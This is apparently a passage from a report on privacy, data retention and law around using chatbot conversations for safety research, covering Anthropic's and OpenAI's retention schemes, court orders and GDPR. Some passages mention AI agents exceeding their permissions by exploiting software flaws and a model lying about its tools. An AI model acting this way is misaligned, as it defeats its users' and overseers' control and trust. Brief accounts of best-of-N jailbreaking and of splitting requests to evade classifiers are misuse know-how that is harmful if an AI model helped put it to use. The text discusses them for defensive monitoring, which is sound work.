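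But checking a grader takes few conversations. A person who read 400 chosen at random could estimate the grader's error rate to within about five percentage points. If the grader is meant to detect a rare fault, reviewers would also need to read several hundred conversations it had flagged. A small permanent staff could do this. OpenAI needs hundreds of contractors because it wants a constant supply of ratings, and checking automated graders doesn't justify reading on that scale.

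Volunteers could supply most of the conversations for those ratings. The conversations needn't be representative, because Project Lily is meant to teach a model to answer better, not to count harms, and flattery and misplaced emojis turn up in ordinary conversations that many people would be willing to share. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's users agreed, OpenAI would have about 900,000 volunteers, and fewer than three conversations from each would keep 500 contractors busy for 200 days. OpenAI could ask at the end of a conversation whether a person may read it, so a user could share her questions about a spreadsheet and keep her questions about her marriage private.

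If OpenAI continues to use the conversations of everyone who hasn't opted out, it should at least warn them, where they will see it, that people may read those conversations. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, and OpenAI could easily put a similar sentence beside its opt-out switch. Some users would then opt out, but that is a reason to include the warning, because it would mean they hadn't understood what they were allowing.

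Sensitive conversations from people who haven't volunteered need stricter conditions. A few employees could read them in a secure environment that prevents copying, and see the memory summary only if the question being studied depends on it. An outside auditor could compare the access logs with each reader's assigned work. OpenAI already keeps such logs, but users have to trust that the company examines them. Readers would also need a simple way to hand back a conversation if they recognised the person in it.

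## Keeping conversations for safety: Anthropic's 30-day rule and the court order against OpenAI

A developer can study a conversation only if someone has kept it. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after the model replies. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models, saying it needed the stored text to detect misuse. Less than three months later, after businesses objected, it announced a way for them to keep the text themselves. It made no such offer to consumers, although a 2025 court order against OpenAI had shown that conversations can be kept despite a promise to delete them.

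### The rule and its reason

Anthropic introduced the rule with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. They are then deleted automatically, unless a safety system has flagged the text or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. If customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, their text is stored there.

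No Anthropic employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. OpenAI sees the same problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation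 might be innocent on its own.

This is a good argument for some kind of memory. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could already count how often an account's requests looked suspicious. But that count would miss an attack made up of requests that each look harmless, and a system needs the text to find such an attack. It doesn't follow that Anthropic itself has to hold the text, and neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks that longer storage has caught.

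### The customers object

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

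The companies had practical reasons. A business that lets another supplier store its clients' data may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. Many companies also work under rules that limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among the people permitted.

On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative that would let its own customers keep zero data retention. The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required data in their own cloud storage (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank classed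 as globally systemically important. Consultation on that scale probably began well before OpenAI's announcement, but a rival's more convenient offer must have made the rule harder to defend. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Who stores the text and who can look

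Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a company can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these conversations. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they alert the company, whose staff investigate.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks across related conversations that stay in storage the customer controls. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff can't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation, for instance to appeal a penalty.

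| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's cloud account |
| How long | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | A rolling window | 30 days, for selected conversations |
| Developer's staff who can read it | A few approved reviewers | None | None |
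| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI in outline |

The last row matters when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A bank's security team has good reason to investigate a stolen password, but a company whose managers are behind it will ignore the alert. OpenAI can act on its outline of the alert. Anthropic's announcement describes no equivalent for EFS, though Anthropic still runs its filters on individual requests.

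Despite the name "zero data retention," both systems retain some data. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, explains that OpenAI's software encrypts the conversations it selects and writes them to the customer's storage rather than OpenAI's, and that the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers after written notice. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Both systems keep images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, because the law requires companies to report them.

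### What the companies have delivered

OpenAI began rolling out its system on 22 September, according to Convective, and its developer documentation now lists the system as an option. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported that EFS was in public beta by 24 November. It works through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but is not yet available to Microsoft's customers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

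Anthropic's June rule is still in effect, although some headlines suggested otherwise. *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The page also describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models for their own internal work with zero data retention until they move to EFS.

This exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that models this capable require monitoring across requests, since it let some customers go without that monitoring for months. Anthropic can reply that a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone, that Anthropic's filters still check every request, and that it can withdraw the exception. Yet Anthropic reported in its announcement that some attackers used login details stolen from business customers, and that such thefts are difficult to detect without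 monitoring traffic. Anthropic evidently decided to accept that risk for a while to keep those customers.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Stored conversations can also reach people neither the user nor the developer had in mind. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, the publishers argued that people were reading their articles in ChatGPT's answers instead of paying for them, and that deleted conversations might prove it. They wanted to know how often a model does something wrong in public use. Safety researchers ask the same kind of question and need the same production data to answer it.

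Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. At a hearing in January 2025, she suggested that users who heard about the lawsuit might delete conversations to hide what they had done, and asked why OpenAI couldn't set such data aside and make it anonymous. The publishers then alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant share of consumers' conversations since the lawsuit began, according to her order of 16 May in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025).

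By then she had changed her position. Her order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), directed OpenAI to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it. Willison (2025) noted with alarm that the order also covered temporary chats and responses to paying API customers, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

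OpenAI called the order sweeping and invasive. Wang answered at a conference on 27 May that nobody would make the data public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. He reasoned that it was permissible to infer that some users wanted to delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

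Some users probably did, but people have more common reasons to delete a chat, such as an illness or a troubled marriage, and the order treated them all alike. The court's position is easier to defend on procedural grounds, because companies in a lawsuit routinely have to stop destroying possible evidence, and nobody can find out whether a deleted conversation mattered.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. For over four months, a ChatGPT user who pressed "delete" did not get the deletion OpenAI had promised. Anthropic's 30-day rule has an exception for legal duties, so the same could happen to Anthropic's users.

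### Twenty million conversations

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million consumer conversations, after removing identifying details. OpenAI had suggested a sample of that size when the publishers wanted 120 million. It then asked to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so some were almost three years old.

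Wang refused to limit the handover to search results. She reasoned that conversations that don't reproduce any articles are also relevant, because they help to show what people use ChatGPT for, and that bears on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. She considered users' privacy adequately protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the text. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He held that a court doesn't have to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence, and he distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

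That last step doesn't follow under Nissenbaum's theory, because a patient who confides in her doctor hasn't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read what she said.

The practical risk to any one person was small. If Marta Kowal, the fictional dialysis nurse, had been in the sample, a lawyer in New York would have been unlikely to recognise the only dialysis clinic in her county. But the sample contained 20 million conversations. If the software left an identifying detail in one conversation in 1,000, then 20,000 of those handed over would still contain one.

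OpenAI's narrower proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI, their opponent, to run the search. A neutral expert working inside OpenAI's systems could have reduced both problems, but with more delay.

In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris read the rulings as a warning to companies about broad demands to preserve data. The risk of such demands gives a regulated business a sound reason to refuse even 30 days of storage by a supplier. If the business keeps the text in its own cloud account, an opponent in a lawsuit can still demand it, but the business would know about the demand and could contest it.

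### Who could change the rules

Consumers had no comparable way to object. One ChatGPT user petitioned Wang against the preservation order, but she rejected the petition, as TechRadar's *New judge's ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT* reports. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans for 30 days, or five years if users allowed training, and neither its June rule nor the September announcement changed that. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains, but not to people using free accounts.

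OpenAI did contest the court orders, partly on its users' behalf, and lost. Most of the businesses Anthropic consulted understood the case for monitoring but objected to who held the data. There are also reasons to treat businesses and private users differently. Developers know who their large customers are, while anyone can open a free account under a false name. A company that receives alerts also has to employ someone to deal with them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, and a private person can't do that.

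None of this justifies giving consumers nothing. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text but the customer holds the encryption key. A consumer's phone could hold such a key, and OpenAI could receive alerts in outline, as it does for businesses. Consumers didn't get such an offer because no single consumer brings in enough revenue to demand one. Anthropic designed EFS with the people whose conversations were at stake, or at least with their employers, and it could convene a panel of ordinary users for the same purpose.

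EFS gives the clinic privacy from Anthropic, but an employer's interests aren't always the employee's. If Marta had asked about her mistake through the clinic's account under the June rule, Anthropic would have kept her words, and strangers there could have read them only under strict conditions. With EFS, her words would be in storage that the clinic controls, under access rules that the clinic writes, and she may have more to fear from the clinic than from Anthropic.

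### Whether research is still possible

Pogorelec reports that under EFS, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models or classifiers. Researchers therefore can't read an example, replay it to a new model or use it to correct a filter that keeps raising false alarms. This has little effect on most of the research described so far, because Anthropic left business customers out of its published Clio results and OpenAI left them out of its deployment simulations.

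The loss is greater for agents. EFS can detect a model that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. Safety researchers need to know about such misbehaviour by models, and WildChat, the public collection of conversations, was a poor guide to agents' faults. But the alert goes to the customer and contains no prompts or answers, and a company may prefer not to tell anyone that its agent broke into its payroll system.

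Suppose 200 companies each give the same model a million tasks, and the model exceeds its permissions once in every 100,000. Each security team would see about ten odd incidents and might blame its own settings. Only someone who could count all 2,000 would see that the model was at fault. OpenAI should be able to do this because it receives the type and severity of each alert. Anthropic could get the same information by asking customers to report monthly totals.

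Totals would show that a problem exists but not how to fix it. Researchers need some complete examples for that, which customers could supply case by case after removing anything confidential. Researchers could also submit a question for a model running in the customer's storage to answer about each conversation. The model would return only the counts, with noise added if they were small. The customer could read the question first and refuse it, which would give businesses a say over each study that consumers don't have.

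## European data-protection law and the Italian case against OpenAI

Large businesses could resist Anthropic's retention rule because Anthropic depends on their money, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people in the European Union regardless of what they spend. It lets a company use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, and national authorities can fine a company that has none. Italy's authority, the Garante, tried to enforce this requirement by fining OpenAI 15 million euros, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

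### The block, the fine and the judgment

A data breach hit ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Garante acted on press reports of the breach and, on 30 March, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, which in effect blocked ChatGPT there. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), OpenAI then offered to cooperate, and the Garante suspended the ban on 11 April. It also ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including a campaign in the Italian mass media about how ChatGPT uses people's data.

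The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It found five violations:

1. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the breach.
2. It had not proved that it had identified a legal ground for training its models on personal data before it began.
3. Its privacy policy did not tell people enough.
4. It had no system for checking users' ages.
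5. It had not carried out the media campaign.

Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers.

The second violation matters most for research on conversations. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports the Garante's announcement that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". According to the court's summary, the decision found, more narrowly, that OpenAI couldn't show it had chosen a legal basis in advance. On that view, a company breaks the law if it uses the data before choosing a legal basis, even if a valid one exists.

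OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, and the judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on the first alone. Under the GDPR, when a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, and the other authorities cooperate with it. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. The Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings.

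The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. Colla disagreed, because under a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the violations before it knew whether the Garante had the power to punish them. Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

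This is a sensible way to stop two authorities from punishing a company for the same thing, but it also means that a company's regulator can change in the middle of a case. OpenAI founded the subsidiary before the Garante's ban, so it can't have done so to escape this fine. Another company might found one for that reason.

The annulment removed the fine and the new campaign but left undecided whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training. The Garante had already taken its decision off its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Ireland now leads on cross-border questions about ChatGPT. The Garante can still handle purely Italian matters and take provisional measures when people need urgent protection.

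The Italian data-protection authority can still fine some foreign developers. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, 158,000 euros, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. That was about 1% of OpenAI's fine. The faults included poor information for users, weak age checks and the late appointment of an EU representative. Only companies with no establishment in the EU need such a representative, so there was presumably no lead authority to take over the case.

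### Which ground could cover safety research

Without a ruling from the court, a developer has to rely on the GDPR and the EDPB's guidance. Colla described the EDPB's 2019 opinion as "soft law", which carries authority but does not bind courts as a regulation does. Three of the GDPR's six legal grounds are plausible for a developer that studies conversations on its own initiative: consent, contract and legitimate interests.

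Under European data-protection law, consent must be free, specific and informed, and the person must actively give it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Leaving on a training setting that OpenAI or Anthropic turned on by default therefore isn't consent, although users can still opt out by turning it off.

A developer could ask users to consent to research that nobody has planned yet. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) accept two kinds of consent for such studies. With broad consent, a person agrees to a defined area of research, and the researchers add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. With dynamic consent, the researchers ask again when a new project comes up. In one example from the guidelines, patients agree that hospitals may use data from their treatment for research, and the hospitals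 ask again after five years. A chatbot developer could ask again more easily than a hospital, because it can put a question on the user's screen at any time.

The contract ground covers what a company must do to provide the service. OpenAI has to process the question from Marta Kowal, the fictional dialysis nurse, to answer it, but doesn't have to test next year's model on that question. The guidelines refer to a case in which an organisation relies on a contract for its first use of the data and on legitimate interests for the research.

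Legitimate interests is therefore the most likely legal ground for research without users' consent. Developers already often rely on it for training, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows this, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). A company that uses this ground must let people object for reasons connected with their own situation. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh theirs.

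### The three steps, applied to replayed conversations

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how authorities should apply this ground to AI models. The EDPB adopted it at the Irish authority's request, three days before the Garante announced its fine. To rely on this ground, a company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own interest. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays users' messages to an unreleased model to forecast its faults, is a good case for testing all three conditions when the messages come from people in the EU.

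The purpose has to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB lists developing a chatbot and improving threat detection as possible examples. A purpose such as "forecasting how often our next model will help users harm themselves" would easily meet these requirements, but "safety" alone might be too vague.

Necessity is harder to show. The data must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The simulation can't measure very rare faults, so OpenAI can't justify the replay by pointing to rare catastrophes.

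For more common faults, the obvious alternative is the public WildChat collection, but forecasts based on it were less accurate than those based on private conversations. Whether they are good enough depends on which part of the EDPB's opinion one follows. The test in the main text is whether an alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", and WildChat would not. But a footnote quotes Miguel Poiares Maduro, who advised the EU's Court of Justice in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. He thought an alternative need not be the most effective one, and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". WildChat could meet that standard for ordinary faults in short chats, but not for agents.

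Maduro's advice did not bind the court, and the main text is the safer guide to what an authority would decide. Even so, the company has to prove necessity. OpenAI at least measured how much worse the alternative was, but a developer that has never tried using volunteers' conversations would find it difficult to show that it needs other users' conversations.

Authorities should also consider how much data OpenAI uses. For most of its models, it used about 200,000 conversations. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a sample that size contains about 20 cases, and chance alone would typically move the count by four or five. OpenAI would learn little from a smaller sample. But GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 200 of every 100,000 answers, so 20,000 conversations would contain about 40 cases and give a more precise estimate than the full sample gives for the rarer fault. OpenAI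 could therefore choose the size of each sample based on how common the fault is.

The last step weighs the user's interest in controlling her own words, and the risk to her, against the benefits of the research. The risk grows with the sensitivity of the text and the scale of the project, and is greater still if she is a child. The benefits go beyond OpenAI's profits. The EDPB says a model that recommends inappropriate content to vulnerable people may threaten their mental health, and so a fundamental right. Research that prevents this protects users, and a benefit to the people whose data the company uses also counts in its favour. Replay does little to the individual unless the text leaks, because nobody makes a decision about her or publishes her words.

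Much then depends on what Marta could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that a company can't settle this by mentioning a practice in its privacy policy. Marta would probably expect OpenAI to store her question. She might guess that the company learns from it in some general way, but she would hardly expect an unreleased model to answer it again months later. In a case about Meta, the owner of Facebook, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest. But it found it "doubtful" that this could outweigh users' interests, given the scale and impact of Meta's processing and the fact that users could not expect it. The doubt was greatest for children. Meta was using the data for personalised advertising, among other things, so its processing affected each user much more than a replay would, but a replay raises the same problem of users' expectations.

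Extra safeguards can tip the balance in a company's favor only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Removing names may earn OpenAI little credit, because the GDPR already requires companies to use no more personal data than they need. Leaving out everyone who has opted out of training counts for more. The EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before the processing starts, among the measures that help, because it goes beyond the ordinary right to object, which depends on the person's own situation. This safeguard is weaker in OpenAI's case because the description of its opt-out switch mentions improving the model but not replaying conversations.

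To fix this, OpenAI could follow the EDPB's other suggestions, which include email campaigns, a delay between collecting data and using them, and publishing the company's own weighing of the interests. For example, it could tell European users that it plans to test its next model on real conversations, show them the switch and wait a month before drawing the sample. OpenAI described the method publicly only after it had analysed the conversations. Replaying ordinary chats would probably pass the test if users had heard about it, but would be doubtful if they had no reason to expect it, however good the purpose.

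### When a company's study counts as research

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. If OpenAI named safety testing as a purpose when it collected Marta's message, it needs no further permission under this rule. Otherwise, it must normally assess whether safety testing is compatible with the original purpose, considering factors such as the context, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for her.

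The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research, which it presumes is compatible with the purpose for which the data were originally collected. This presumption doesn't provide a legal ground, so the company still has to pass the three steps. Researchers may also keep data for longer, refuse deletion requests that would seriously impair their work and, if the research serves a public interest, reject some objections. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data where that is enough, and otherwise data without direct identifiers wherever possible.

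Calling a study "research" therefore adds duties under the American Common Rule but removes some under the GDPR, which gives a developer in Europe good reason to use the label.

The GDPR's preamble favours a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB narrows this with six factors in its guidelines, which it adopted in April 2026 as a version for public consultation:

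1. The work is methodical and systematic.
2. It follows the ethical standards of its field.
3. Others can check and criticise it, and the researchers share the results.
4. Qualified researchers carry it out independently.
5. It aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also makes money.
6. It could contribute something new.

A study that meets all six criteria presumably counts as research. If it fails any of them, the company has to explain why it should still count. According to the EDPB's plain-language factsheet, *Scientific research* (2026), the work must be "genuinely scientific".

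In one of the EDPB's examples of research, an AI start-up and a university study bias in generative models. The university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The start-up may also profit from the results. The EDPB does not count as research another example, in which a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing and shares the results with nobody.

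OpenAI's paper on deployment simulation is closer to the start-up's work. The team registered its predictions, published its errors and described a method that others can use. It would have more trouble showing independence, since OpenAI employs the researchers and sells the models they were testing. A routine check before each release, with results that never leave the company, is closer to the retailer's analysis. It has a better aim than the retailer's, preventing harm, but nobody outside can criticise it and it serves a business decision. The lack of publication does not necessarily rule it out as scientific research, because the EDPB accepts that trade secrets can limit what a company shares and that it may share results later. Still, a developer would need a real plan to publish, and it would have to make the case for each kind of work, since one published paper would not make all its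 internal testing scientific research.

The second factor also makes the privilege harder to rely on. The ethical standards the EDPB has in mind include respect for people's autonomy, consent to take part in research, and oversight. A developer that doesn't ask users for consent and has no independent reviewer has a weak case for meeting them. It also can't easily avoid telling users about the research. Under the GDPR, researchers don't have to notify people when that would take disproportionate effort, but only if they got the data from someone else. This exemption wouldn't cover Marta's question, because she typed it into ChatGPT herself.

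### Health, sex life and belief

Even a study that passes all these tests may be unlawful because of the kind of data it uses. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and several other matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The prohibition also covers information that indirectly reveals such facts. For example, a man who asks how to fast during Ramadan while taking insulin reveals his religion and his diabetes.

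This is a serious obstacle for safety researchers, because the conversations they most need to study are often about illness, sex or despair. When OpenAI counted the users who showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, its software inferred facts about people's health. Doing the same with European users requires one of the exceptions. Software has to analyse a message to find out that it is sensitive, so researchers could not avoid the problem by excluding sensitive conversations. Excluding them would also leave researchers with mostly harmless chats.

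One exception is explicit consent, which is stricter than ordinary consent. Another covers data that a person has plainly chosen to make public. WildChat's users came close to doing this, but ordinary ChatGPT users have not. A third applies when EU or national law authorises research on such data and sets specific safeguards, so whether it applies may vary by country.

A user's explicit consent also can't cover the other people in a conversation, such as Marta's patient, whose health data Article 9 protects too. A rule that relied on explicit consent alone would either exclude most conversations about a relative's illness or wrongly treat the user's consent as valid for her family.

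The third exception is therefore the most promising, and an example in the EDPB's guidelines offers a possible model for it. In the example, a public agency holds diaries that teachers and school nurses keep on pupils' behaviour and well-being. The law lets approved researchers study these records with the names removed, through a secure system that allows them to download only aggregated results. They also need ethical approval to use health data. The diaries are about as private as conversations with a chatbot, and the children they describe never agreed to be studied. A law could allow safety research under similar conditions without requiring each user's consent.

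The EDPB points out that the EU's AI Act contains special rules on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Lawmakers could follow that precedent and write an equally specific rule for studies of how chatbots treat people in crisis.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

Such a rule would fit into a reform already under way, but lawmakers have so far argued mainly about training. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, citing an "urgent need to restore Europe's competitiveness", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that a new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. Testing would clearly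 have included replaying conversations to a new model.

The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would no longer count as personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. If OpenAI gave outside researchers conversations without names, the GDPR might then not apply to the researchers, although it would still apply to OpenAI.

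The Council, which represents the member states, changed its mind about the AI article. Its first draft compromise dropped the new definitions of personal data and scientific research, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council opposed Article 88c, going further than the EU's data-protection bodies, which had supported the article on condition that it included safeguards, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. But on 21 October the member states agreed on a position that includes a similar article, now numbered 88 bis. It would let companies use personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The existing definition of personal data would stay, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

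None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission will negotiate. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, in its *Data Privacy Ranking*, counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the Parliament. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in October.

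Supporters of the Digital Omnibus want clearer rules for companies, and some think the Council is too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council was about to deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed while strengthening the EDPB. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's version "digital expropriation" and says it contains massive loopholes for AI companies. EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, argues in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that lawmakers should reject the package entirely.

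For safety research, the change would probably matter less than either side suggests. Article 88 bis refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, so a developer would presumably still have to show that it needs the data and that users' interests do not outweigh its own. The reform would mainly settle whether AI development can be a legitimate interest, which is the easiest of the three steps for a safety study. The critics' complaint is stronger when applied to the article's scope. The article treats testing a model for suicidal advice and training a more addictive companion alike, so it gives developers no particular reason to use conversations for safety. An article limited to testing would have helped safety research without making it easier to train on everyone's private conversations.

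### Laws that push developers to look

Other EU laws instead give developers a reason to study users' conversations, because a company can't manage risks that it refuses to look for. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society widely. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authorities without undue delay.

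ChatGPT will soon have further duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox under the stricter rules for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The three have until the end of December to comply, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026). They must assess risks including those to minors and to people's mental well-being. They may also have to give data to independent researchers approved by a regulator, which could eventually let outsiders check OpenAI's figures on users in crisis.

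The Garante's case contained the same tension. The privacy authority penalized OpenAI partly for not checking its users' ages, although age checks require collecting more information about them.

A developer's duties under the AI Act make it easier to show that a safety study has a legitimate purpose, and they give that purpose more weight against users' interests. Legal obligation, another of the GDPR's six grounds for processing data, is a weak basis for replaying 200,000 conversations, because the AI Act requires developers to assess risks but does not require them to use private conversations to do it. They still have to consider whether volunteers' conversations or aggregated summaries would be enough.

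The claim is much stronger for a single incident. If a man dies after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, OpenAI can't report properly on what happened without reading the conversation, and no public dataset could replace it.

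## Who reviews the research: Microsoft's internal board and the alternatives

Data-protection authorities usually step in after a company has used people's data, whereas an ethics board reviews a study before it starts. The Common Rule, the US regulation that requires such boards, seldom binds AI developers, so they can set up their own review or do without one. Microsoft has set up an internal board, and its researchers name it in their papers.

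### The Copilot study

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied whether people change how they use a chatbot as they gain experience. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024, through more than 800,000 conversations, and found that most people's habits hardly changed. The study examined ordinary use rather than safety, but it needed the same kind of access to private conversations as safety research does.

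Microsoft Research's "Ethics, Privacy, and Compliance review" approved the research plan and the use of the data. The researchers relied on the Microsoft Privacy Statement for permission. Automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses, ZIP codes, and Social Security and credit card numbers before the researchers received the conversations. A language model then classified each conversation, and the researchers worked from files that contained only the model's labels and measurements such as sentence length. They published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

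The two authors also had to check one of their classifiers against human judgement, so they read 300 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, rather than Copilot conversations. This protected Copilot users' privacy, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifier was on their conversations, which differ a great deal from WildChat's.

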